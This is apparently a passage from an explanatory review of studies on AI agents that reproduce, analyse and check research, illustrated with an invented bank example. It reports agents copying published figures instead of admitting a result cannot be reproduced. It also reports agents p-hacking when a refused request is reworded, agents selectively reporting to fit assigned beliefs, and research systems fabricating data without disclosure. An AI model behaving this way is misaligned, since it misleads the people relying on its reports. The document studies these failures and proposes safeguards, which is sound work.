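Codex used the model GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved 97.4% of the tasks on the corrected CORE-Bench. Part of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the condition of the files. CORE-Bench takes its papers from a website that requires authors to supply a working software environment, whereas many packages in the newer test lacked software components or pointed to folders on the original author's computer. The agents also did better when they could see a paper's title and authors. On the social science tasks in the original CORE-Bench, both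 scored 100% with that information, but without it Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. This suggests that some of the perfect scores came from looking up or inferring published answers.

The ten impossible tasks test whether an agent can recognise that a result can't be reproduced, a skill an auditor needs. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the code and data. When the researchers also gave them the published paper, Claude Code got the impossible tasks wrong in about 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in about three. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it.

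In another version, the agents received the paper and an instruction to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose results close to the published ones. Codex got about 12 of 30 attempts wrong, and Claude Code got about nine wrong. That was slightly fewer than Claude Code got wrong with the paper alone, so access to the answer seems to have been enough to mislead it. Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but a similar error could happen at a bank. If a manager asks an agent to "confirm last quarter's departure figures" and attaches the old report, the agent may return the old figures even if the records behind them are missing.

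The same problem could affect systems that use a published result as their target. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that reads a paper and writes new code to recreate its tables. A language model scores the match from 0 to 100, and the system keeps revising the code until the score reaches 95 or it runs out of attempts. They tested it on one sociology paper. They expect that running the code and comparing the results will help with the kinds of error that AI-led teams missed in 2024. It should catch crashes and mismatches. But if a coding error produced the published table, a system that revises its code until it matches the table may repeat the error.

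### A competition with no human-only teams

The third study, *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026), describes a ten-day prediction competition held in October 2025 with 29 teams and 80 participants. The 17 challenges came from six industries, including retail banking, where teams had to predict fraud and loan defaults. The organisers generated the data and put some of the useful information into images, documents and other extra files. They checked that standard methods did badly when applied to the main table alone.

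They also entered AI systems that worked without human help, and compared their results with the teams'. In the revised version of the report, the best of these, MorphMind, would have finished ninth. The researchers conclude that collaboration between people and AI "outperforms either humans or AI alone".

The competition doesn't show how well people do without AI, because every team was free to use it. The best teams might have done just as well without it, or far worse. Participants' accounts give some idea of what people contributed. In healthcare, several compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which they knew but the data did not contain. Some teams found that the elaborate methods AI suggested made their predictions worse. Others tried autonomous agents, found them expensive and hard to direct, and went back to guiding the AI step by step. These accounts are evidence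 of how people worked, but nobody tested how they would have done with a different approach.

The comparison with AI alone is also uneven. Each agent had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17. Teams had ten days, up to four members, and as many as 100 submissions per challenge. With more time, an agent might have looked at the images it had ignored, or it might have kept refining the same standard model. The datasets are public, so other researchers could test this by running the agents for longer.

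The scoring favours the agents. For a challenge with n entrants, a team in place r receives

q = (n − r) / (n − 1)

and a team that doesn't enter receives zero. The overall score is the average across the six industries. A team that won both banking challenges and skipped everything else would score 1/6, or about 0.167. That is above the median of 0.156, so the median probably reflects how many challenges teams skipped more than how good their work was. MorphMind attempted everything and scored 0.510, which means that it beat about half the teams that entered a typical challenge. The best team scored 0.860.

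The report discloses that two of its authors, Xun Xian and Jie Ding, are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind. MorphMind's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Ding as a founder, and its team page lists Ding as chief executive. The company sells AI "research partners" to experts, so it benefits if MorphMind ranks first among the AI systems and if readers conclude that experts are still needed.

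Another reason to be careful with the ranking of tools is that the revised report may have reused an older result for Claude Code. It gives Claude Code 0.458 overall and 0.553 in retail banking, using Claude Opus 4.7. The original version gave the same two scores using the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two different models are unlikely to match so closely. If the revised report did reuse the result, MorphMind had the benefit of a newer model.

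### Why the verdicts differ

None of these studies compares people alone, people with AI, and a capable agent alone under similar conditions. The table shows which groups each study included.

| Study | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone | Time allowed | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction events, 2024 | 33 teams | 35 teams | No, but 35 teams relayed a chatbot's instructions | 7 hours | Completion and errors found |
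| CORE-Bench experiment, 2026 | 25 sessions | 25 sessions | No separate group | 3 hours | Speed |
| AgentDS, 2025 and later | None | 29 teams | Several systems | 10 days for teams, 10 minutes per challenge for agents | Accuracy of predictions |
| Social science papers, 2026 | None | None | 2 agents | Not a comparison with people | Correct results |

Better models and software explain much of the difference in completion. The AI-led teams' 37% is a poor guide to current agents, some of which solve every task on CORE-Bench. The 2024 finding about major errors is harder to dismiss as outdated, because none of the later studies in the table measured whether people with AI find more mistakes. Newer models may have fixed the problem or made it worse.

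The choice of measure matters just as much. Suppose the bank asks a colleague to rerun last year's study of departing customers, in which a bad merge counted one customer six times. With an agent, the colleague gets the same totals in half the time. This would count as a success in a study of speed or completion, but as a failure in a study of error-finding, because the bank still has the wrong number and is now more confident in it.

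A fair test of collaboration also compares the human-AI combination with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made this comparison across 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that the combination did worse on average. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As an agent improves, then, an analyst who used to raise its accuracy may start to lower it by overruling correct answers.

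Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and better results in creative ones. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) concludes that AI should help people formulate ideas and that automating judgement fails. Results from the 2024 events only partly fit this pattern. AI-assisted teams did worse at spotting major errors, which takes judgement, but did no better at devising robustness checks, which is closer to creative work. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues can't settle how people work with agents from 2026, and its averages don't show when a person should step in. Experiments with human gates, points where the work stops until a person approves it, are a better way to study when people should intervene.

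### Scoring people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want researchers to make such comparisons routinely. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together and receive a joint score. They expect this to steer developers towards helping people rather than replacing them, and to reward qualities that tests of AI alone may not measure, such as whether a person can understand the AI's work.

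*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* builds on the proposal and cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may find its mistakes harder to predict. In an invented example from the bank, agent A classifies 90% of customers correctly, and all its mistakes involve joint accounts. Agent B classifies 93% correctly, but its mistakes are scattered. An analyst who knows where A goes wrong can check every joint account and bring its accuracy close to 100%, while B stays near 93% unless the analyst checks every customer. A centaur evaluation would therefore rank A first, even though B would score higher on a benchmark of AI alone.

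Haupt and Brynjolfsson also suggest using crowdworkers, running randomised trials and keeping permanent leaderboards. They treat the joint result as the output of a production function, which can be written f(h, a), where h is the people and a is the AI. If the same analysts switch from model a₁ to model a₂, the new model's effect on the joint result is f(h, a₂) − f(h, a₁). If the analysts receive training and keep the same model, the experiment measures the value of the training.

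The difficulty is that h varies so much. In the 2024 events, the number of major errors a team found had a standard deviation of about 2 across the human-only and AI-assisted groups. A common rule for the number of teams needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect half an error per team, it would need 16 × 4 / 0.25, or about 256 teams in each group. With three people in a team, that is more than 1,500 researchers for a single comparison, and Brodeur and colleagues had 288 for all three groups. Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to recruit, but few of them could audit a statistical analysis.

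Such experiments also take so long that the models can be out of date before the results appear. The last of the 2024 events was in November, and the paper came out in 2026. Nadgir and colleagues published much faster, but their experiment used GPT-5.4, and within months Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's undated page *AI Centaur Benchmarks* describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations as still in preparation.

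To limit the cost, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* proposes three tiers of evaluation. Developers would screen every model with ordinary benchmarks, use simulated people to refine how it collaborates, and recruit real participants only when a system is close to release or when researchers need a baseline for a new field. The paper accepts that simulated people are probably less tired, biased and varied than real users. These traits help determine whether an analyst notices an error.

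Benchmark designers can also predetermine the result through the tasks they choose. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, requires tasks that leading coding agents can't solve alone and that people would find inefficient to do by hand. This is a sensible way to study how well people and agents work together when they have to, but it can't show how often they have to, because the designers exclude any task that an agent can handle by itself. AgentDS has a milder version of this problem, since its organisers built the challenges to reward specialist knowledge.

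A bank could get a useful answer more cheaply by having the same analysts work both with and without an agent, as the CORE-Bench evaluators did, so that differences in skill matter less. Five analysts could each review ten old projects with known errors, five with the agent and five without, in random order. The bank would record their hours and the errors they found, and could also run the agent alone. Five people would still be a small sample, but they would be the people whose work the bank is thinking of changing. To test the next model, the bank would need new projects, because its analysts would remember the errors in the old ones.

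## Which choices does an AI analyst make that nobody sees?

In the 2024 reproduction events, teams that used ChatGPT missed major errors that other teams found. An analysis without errors can also mislead, because most questions allow several reasonable analyses that can give different answers. A specification is one complete set of choices about the sample, the variables, the statistical model and the test.

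Suppose the bank lowers cash-machine fees for 10,000 customers picked at random and keeps the old fees for another 10,000. Six months later, it asks an agent whether the lower fees kept customers from leaving. With the invented figures below, the answer depends on what counts as leaving.

| What counts as leaving | Left with lower fees | Left with old fees | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the account | 400 | 480 | Lower fees kept customers |
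| Moving one's salary to another bank | 900 | 880 | No sign that lower fees kept customers |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of 80 closed accounts, but it could easily explain a difference of 20 salaries. Both rows can be right, because lower fees may give people less reason to close an account they have stopped using without persuading anyone to keep using it. An agent that chooses the first row will write code that runs, do the arithmetic correctly and report that the fee cut worked. The manager won't learn about the second row unless someone asks.

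With three definitions of leaving, two ways to handle missing ages, three time windows, four sets of background variables and two statistical tests, the agent can choose among 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 specifications.

### Twenty-nine teams and one football dataset

Researchers knew about this problem before they had AI agents. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). A result is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect.

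The teams also disagreed about the size of the effect. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89, which means darker-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than lighter-skinned players, to 2.93, which means they had nearly three times the odds (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

Competent people can differ this much because they have to make many choices that the data don't determine. They must decide what to do with players whose skin tone nobody rated, whether a "medium" tone counts as dark, and whether to adjust for a player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls.

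In a later study, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The researchers afterwards coded the choices each team had made. Balaji and colleagues report that these coded choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, so most of the disagreement came from something nobody had recorded in a usable form.

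Studies like these are rare because they take so much work. One in finance involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined labour, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026).

### Thousands of agents on the same data

Agents make such studies cheap. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses using four language models and three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. With the surveys, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, and reported whether the results supported the hypothesis.

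Another AI model, the auditor, read each agent's full record and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or an unsuitable method. About 67% of runs passed. Agents whose runs passed still disagreed about whether the hypotheses were supported, and on the television question some of their estimates were positive and others negative. The researchers traced these differences to specific choices, such as how many background variables to include and whether to pool surveys from different years.

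Agents' conclusions can resemble people's on average but vary in a different way. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares the original football reports with agents' analyses of the same data, scoring each on how strongly it supports a yes. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agents' analyses supported a yes. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' scores formed two tight clusters, one at a moderate yes and one at a weak no.

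*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that even the same model, with the same prompt and settings, can give different results. The models in that experiment wrote their code in one go, for one task on one dataset, so agents that can check and revise their work may vary more or less. Still, a manager who runs an agent once cannot know whether a second run would give the same result.

### Why some studies find more agreement

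How much agents disagree depends partly on how much the question leaves open. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in an S&P 500 index fund from 2015 to 2024. When agents tested whether trading volume had grown, those that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be true if the price per share rose. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the volume estimates.

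The middle half of those estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. For the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, the middle half spanned only 0.4 points, probably because its meaning is more settled. Bertran and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by choosing the quantity to estimate in advance, so the variation they found came from later choices.

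The choice of AI model also matters. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one standard measure, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, and the range of volume estimates shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who had run only Codex might have taken this agreement as evidence that the answer was reliable, when it arose because nearly all the agents chose the same method.

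The prompt can also produce misleading agreement among agents. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance study worked with relative changes. Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have favoured trend lines.

They also tried to make the agents converge. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread in results almost unchanged, even though 42% of the agents changed their measure. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80–99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

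Studies in this area disagree most sharply about whether assigning an agent a belief affects its results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex the immigration question from the 73-team study. Both agents used varied methods and mostly produced estimates close to those of the human teams. When told they were researchers who believed immigration reduces support for social policy, the agents changed their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved.

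Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used the same question and found the opposite, though their experiment differed in several ways. Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raises support for the welfare state, while those with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

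| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | An anti-immigration belief against no stated belief | An anti-immigration belief against a pro-immigration belief |
| Statistical models fitted per run | Left to the agent: on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex | 100, in ten rounds of ten |
| Result that counted | The average of all the run's estimates | The one estimate the agent chose to report |
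| AI models | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Mainly Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 |

The repeated rounds probably explain much of the gap between the two groups in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. The groups' results were nearly identical after the first round. The gap grew as agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and it widened again when each agent picked one result to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

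Averaging every estimate in a run, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, hides the effect of choosing which one to report. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. For a bank, the single reported result is more relevant than the average, because a manager usually receives one figure.

### How a client's wording can steer the answer

Clients often let an analyst know what they hope to hear. Bertran and colleagues tested how such cues affect AI agents by using five versions of their prompt. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but asking agents to look for support made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for support, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more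 than half of the runs under the two prompts that asked for support, compared with less than a quarter under the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

Searching works because chance eventually supplies a significant result. If there is no real effect and an analyst tries *k* independent tests, the probability that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is

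1 − 0.95^k

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. The chance is usually lower when specifications use the same data, because they overlap, but it still rises with every attempt. If a report contains only the successful attempt, readers can't tell that there were others.

In a study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. As Balani and Panda (2026) recount in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but searched systematically through specifications when the researchers reworded the request. Designs that left more choices open allowed more inflated results. Refusals are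 therefore weak protection, because they depend on how the request is phrased, and a client may innocently use a phrasing that the agents accept.

A search for favourable results can also change the conclusion while barely changing the estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to favour results that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, so anyone who compared only those would have seen almost nothing wrong, but the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from two in 20 to 18 in 20. Codex's count rose from three to five, which could be chance. Claude Code rarely loosened a written rule for what would count as support. More often it planned without one, and at least ten of the 12 runs with no rule declared the hypothesis supported.

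Balani and Panda separate changes in the facts from changes in tone. They gave a language model ready-made summaries of four studies and varied the instructions, collecting 480 responses. Another language model judged whether each response had reached the wrong conclusion about the data. The table shows how often it judged the conclusion to be wrong.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to look for significance |
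|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When asked to criticize harshly, the model cast doubt on a sound result, for instance by calling its consistency suspicious. A bank that asks an agent to harshly criticize a successful fee trial may therefore abandon a policy that works.

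The 100% is stranger because most of those responses correctly declined to claim a positive effect, but then presented the small study as good evidence that there was none. The request for significance had made the model overconfident in the other direction.

Tone changed more widely. When the apparent effect had another explanation, a request for harsh criticism changed the tone of 83% of responses but none of the conclusions. The tone figures for other cases are less clear, because the judge often marked the same response as changed "only" in tone and as factually wrong. The experiment tested how a model describes results that somebody else has calculated, so it doesn't cover any of the choices an agent makes before that point.

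### Choices that are simply wrong

Some choices are indefensible even though the code runs. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, to measure whether agents choose valid statistical tests. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset. The agent must choose a test itself, run it, report a p-value and decide whether the data support an effect.

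In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also differ in purity, the share of the sample that is cancer cells. A few extreme tumours dominate the data. GPT-5.4 noticed them but still fitted an ordinary straight line, which extreme points can pull a long way, and wrote a fluent report of a highly significant link. The right choice was a test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values and shows no significant link here.

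P-Bench scores an answer in two ways. The looser score requires only the right decision. The stricter one also requires a p-value close to the reference answer, after converting both to a scale that measures strength of evidence:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, and the two z values must differ by less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.04, an answer of 0.02 passes but 0.01 just fails, even though all three p-values lead to the same decision.

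| GPT-5.4's score | Right decision | Right decision and close p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 92.9% | 64.7% |
| Hard tasks | 58.3% | 30.5% |

The hard tasks need specialised methods or contain planted data problems. Random guessing would get about half of their yes-or-no decisions right. Many of GPT-5.4's correct decisions also came with a p-value far from the reference value, so scoring only the decision makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

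Like any reference-based scoring, the strict score may count some different but valid tests as mismatches. The researchers left method choice out of their training reward because several procedures may be defensible. They also built the benchmark alongside their own small model, Fisher-R1, which beats GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, and stronger general models have appeared since. The planted problems are still a useful warning, because a statistician should notice them but a reader of the final report usually can't.

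### What one clean report leaves out

A reviewer can catch the wrong test by looking at the data, but selective reporting is harder to catch because the reported analysis may have nothing wrong with it. In the experiment on beliefs, Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check all 160 final reports for major errors in method, and 86% passed. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and did not know that an AI had done the work. For 78% of those 40, a majority of the three reviewers found no major error.

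The 78% is a rough figure because the reviewers often disagreed and saw only about as much detail as a published paper normally contains. Neither side's reports failed the AI review significantly more often than the other's, so removing the faulty reports left two sets of acceptable analyses with opposing conclusions. A manager who received one of these analyses would have had no reason to suspect that others reached the opposite conclusion.

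Reports also omit some choices that the analyst did make. Balaji and colleagues compared code with written reports for 204 of the football analyses that Bertran and colleagues had generated with AI agents, and for human teams that had shared their code. Roughly 7–9% of the decisions in the code appeared nowhere in the text. They could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the text alone, so the agents' reports were somewhat more complete.

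In those analyses, the method an agent used to calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, explained whether it found bias better than any other choice the researchers examined. Managers are unlikely to ask about this method, and many would not know that it was a choice.

Systems that carry out whole research projects have similar faults. According to the notes in *llm research*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) studied two such systems and found that both often used only part of a dataset, or made up new data, without disclosing it in the final paper. The researchers concluded that these flaws are largely invisible in the paper and proposed auditing the full record of the work.

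A reviewer who reruns the bank's fee analysis will get 400 and 480 closed accounts, matching the report, and can confirm that the code is correct. To find out whether the agent also counted salaries and left them out, the reviewer needs the agent's record. If the agent never counted them, the record won't help either, and someone has to think of salaries independently.

### Running many analyses

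One remedy is to run the analysis many times and look at the whole range of answers. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit 100 statistical models and write a report, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle. They propose an "m-value" to summarise the results:

m = the share of plausible analyses whose result is at least as extreme as the reported one

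If the bank ran 200 plausible analyses of the fee trial and only six showed a benefit as large as the one in the report, m would be 6/200, or 0.03. The reported result would be unusual among those the bank might have received. Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the immigration study by human teams and found that 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the same range, the figure would be about 5%.

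The agents' runs may not cover every plausible analysis. If agents never try an approach that people use, a human analysis can look extreme only because it takes that approach. None of Gao and Xiao's agents, for example, used the method that most human teams preferred. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers, which helps if the models tend to choose different methods. The runs also have to be independent. Gao and Xiao had to isolate their agents after some found and copied one another's work in trial runs.

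Gao and Xiao tried a more organised version on ten published papers. One agent listed the choices each study could have made, another judged which were valid before seeing any results, and a third ran the valid combinations, or specifications. The cost was usually around $56 per paper. Most effects kept their direction in most specifications, but statistical significance often disappeared, and for two papers no specification supported the published conclusion. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition.

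A low percentage does not prove that a paper is wrong, because the method counts every specification equally, however similar some of them are. Deciding which specifications to count also takes judgement. The agents rated about a third of the options they had listed as neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Gao and Xiao kept the papers anonymous, so outsiders can't check those ratings against the originals.

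*Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody is sure what to conclude from many such results. If 90 of the bank's 144 specifications favour the fee cut, that may only mean that more of them count closed accounts than count salaries. The managers have to decide which kind of customer they want to keep, and the number of specifications on each side is irrelevant to that decision.

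### Logging choices and fixing the plan

A complete log shows a reviewer which analyses the agent ran and discarded, but it only helps if someone can find the important choices in it. A fixed checklist may not be enough for that. Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 recorded decisions into preset categories, and Balaji and colleagues note that a third of them fitted no category. Balaji and colleagues instead use language models to group the decisions they find in the code, and they link each decision to the lines it came from so that a person can check it. Bertran and colleagues also propose that analysts publish their prompts, which would show whether the client had asked for a particular answer.

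Fixing choices before the analysis leaves the analyst fewer options to search through. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification for the football analysis, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's result. The plan should also include the rule for reaching a verdict, because Claude Code tended to omit it when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to favour the hypothesis. For the fee trial, the bank could write down the definition of leaving, the test, and the smallest difference that would justify the cost of lower fees.

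Following a fixed plan can still give a wrong answer. If the plan requires an ordinary straight-line fit and the data turn out to contain a few extreme values, the agent will make the same error GPT-5.4 made in P-Bench. The agent therefore needs permission to depart from the plan, but it must report both results when it does.

A written plan also doesn't prove that it came before the analysis. Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan before they collect the data, so that they can't choose the analysis after seeing the results. But when the data already exist, an agent can try 100 analyses in 15 minutes, and the client can then register the one that gave the result they wanted.

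*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution for studies in which a language model labels the data. Suppose the bank uses one to decide which of its 50,000 complaint letters are about fees. An analyst could reword the prompt until the count suited the argument. Under the proposed protocol, the analyst registers the prompt, the settings and the analysis, then runs them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model did not exist when the prompt was registered, the analyst cannot have tuned the prompt to it.

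They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. About 73% of the time, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. In the part of the experiment they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared. About a quarter of the false effects survived in the larger test. The protocol also covers only the labelling, so an analyst could still choose a convenient definition of leaving after the labelling was done.

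For questions about departures, the bank can do something closer to ordinary preregistration, because new data arrive every month. It can let an agent explore last year's records freely, then register one specification and have the agent run it on the next six months of departures. This takes half a year, and it works only if the bank's fees, branches and customers' circumstances don't change so much in the meantime that the original question no longer applies.

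## Where should people check an AI's analysis, and does checking work?

A registered plan settles some choices in advance, but somebody still has to notice when an agent departs from the plan or when the plan is bad. Companies usually give that job to a person at a "human gate", a point where the work waits for approval. The bank could put a gate at the definition of leaving, the merged table or the finished report. An analyst reviewing the definition might think of customers who move their salaries elsewhere, while one reviewing the finished report would have to notice that it never mentions them.

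### The same model with and without gates

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested gates on economic research. (This Zhu is different from the one behind the six-level scale for data agents.) Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), divides a study among eight agents that do jobs such as proposing questions, building the dataset, running the statistics and drafting the paper.

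The work stops three times for a person to make a decision. The person first picks the research question. Then, before seeing the final estimates, they judge whether the study's design can show that one thing caused another, which economists call identification. Finally, they decide whether to publish. In the bank's study, someone should object at the second stop that old records can't show whether fees drove customers away.

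HLER also uses fixed code instead of the language model to build the dataset and run the statistics, so the same instructions always give the same numbers. In the comparison version, the model wrote its own code for both tasks, and the work moved from stage to stage without stopping. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the reasoning steps they shared.

The researchers ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 main runs. Three experts then judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal design was credible, and whether the text matched the results.

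| | Gates and fixed code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible causal design | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with results | 78% | 29% |
| Critical failure, as the researchers counted it | 16% | 72% |

Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 of the failed runs without gates and fixed code, but in only three of the failed runs with them.

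Zhu and colleagues expected the largest gain on the data least familiar to the model. The gain was largest on a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. A search for that register in PubMed, a database of medical literature, returned only two results. The evidence for the prediction comes from this dataset alone, because the others don't follow the pattern. UK Biobank, with 18,601 results, showed a larger gain than a Chinese survey of older people, with 5,175.

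### What the 16% leaves out

In the table, 35% of runs with gates lacked a credible causal design, yet only 16% had a critical failure of any kind, so at least 19 of the 100 gated runs had a bad design but were not counted as failures. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as successful containment, rather than a failure, if the person at the gate saw a flaw and refused to publish. Under this rule, a gatekeeper who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero.

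The rule makes sense for a bank that mainly wants to avoid acting on a wrong report, but less so for one that needs an answer. For the second bank, the useful figure is how many runs passed all three tests, which was 28 of 100 without gates or fixed code and at most 65 of 100 with both. It could be much lower than 65 if different runs failed different tests. The researchers don't report how many studies the gates stopped, or whether any of those studies were sound.

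The same three raters judged every run without knowing which version had produced the study. But they also evaluated the gate decisions, which only the gated version had, so a record that ended in a refusal would have revealed that the gated version produced it.

Much less is known about the people who made decisions at the gates. The paper refers to a "human PI", or principal investigator, without saying how many people filled the role, what they knew about each dataset or whether they were the researchers themselves. Nobody measured how long they spent on a decision or whether two of them would have agreed. Only the gated version had AI "approval agents", so AI may have done some of the checking.

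A gate worked well in one case. HLER proposed to estimate whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, by comparing rural people with city dwellers before and after the scheme began. This comparison only works if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a test in the fixed code showed clearly that they weren't. The AI reviewers at first played this down and suggested repairs. Over several rounds they treated it more seriously, and the person at the last gate refused to publish. That person had an unambiguous test result to go on, but no comparable test would show an analyst that a definition of leaving was poor.

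### Gates or fixed code?

The main experiment changed the gates and the code together. To separate their effects, the researchers ran another 80 studies on two of the Chinese surveys, with 20 for each combination. The table shows the share of studies with a critical failure.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Removing the gates from the full system raised failures from four runs in 20 to seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Removing the fixed code raised them from four to nine. Gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, averaged across systems with and without fixed code, and fixed code lowered it by 30, averaged across systems with and without gates. Part of the gates' effect also comes from the counting rule, because only a gate can turn a bad study into a contained one. The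 evidence is stronger for fixed code than for gates, which is surprising because the paper's title says that human attention is all you need.

It isn't clear why fixed code helped so much. In the main experiment, faulty data processing was the primary problem in only one failed run of each version, so the model's own code seldom broke in a way the raters noticed. Fixed code may have helped by giving the model reliable numbers to write about. The researchers also see signs that gates and fixed code work better together, but the difference is about two runs, and they call this result exploratory.

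The bank could adopt fixed code without hiring anyone. If its data team writes and tests one program that merges branch and internet records, nobody has to check a new merge in every study. Someone would still have to check the program, and an error in it would affect every study in the same way.

### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for how a reviewer should divide a fixed amount of effort between a gate at one stage and general oversight of the whole project. The best share for the gate is

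share = (1/a) × log(c × n × a / z)

where log is the natural logarithm, a is the productivity of effort at the gate, z is its productivity in general oversight, and n is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces at that stage. The shape parameter c describes how the candidates vary in quality, with higher values meaning that they are more alike.

If a and z are both 4, c is 1.5 and n is 4, the share is log(6)/4, or about 0.45, so the reviewer should spend a little under half the available effort at the gate. Doubling the number of candidates, n, to eight raises the share to 0.62. If c and n are both 1, the share is log(1)/4, which is zero, so there should be no gate.

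The formula follows from an assumed equation for the quality Q of the work, where s is the share of effort spent at the gate:

log Q = constant + z(1 − s) − c × n × e^(−a × s)

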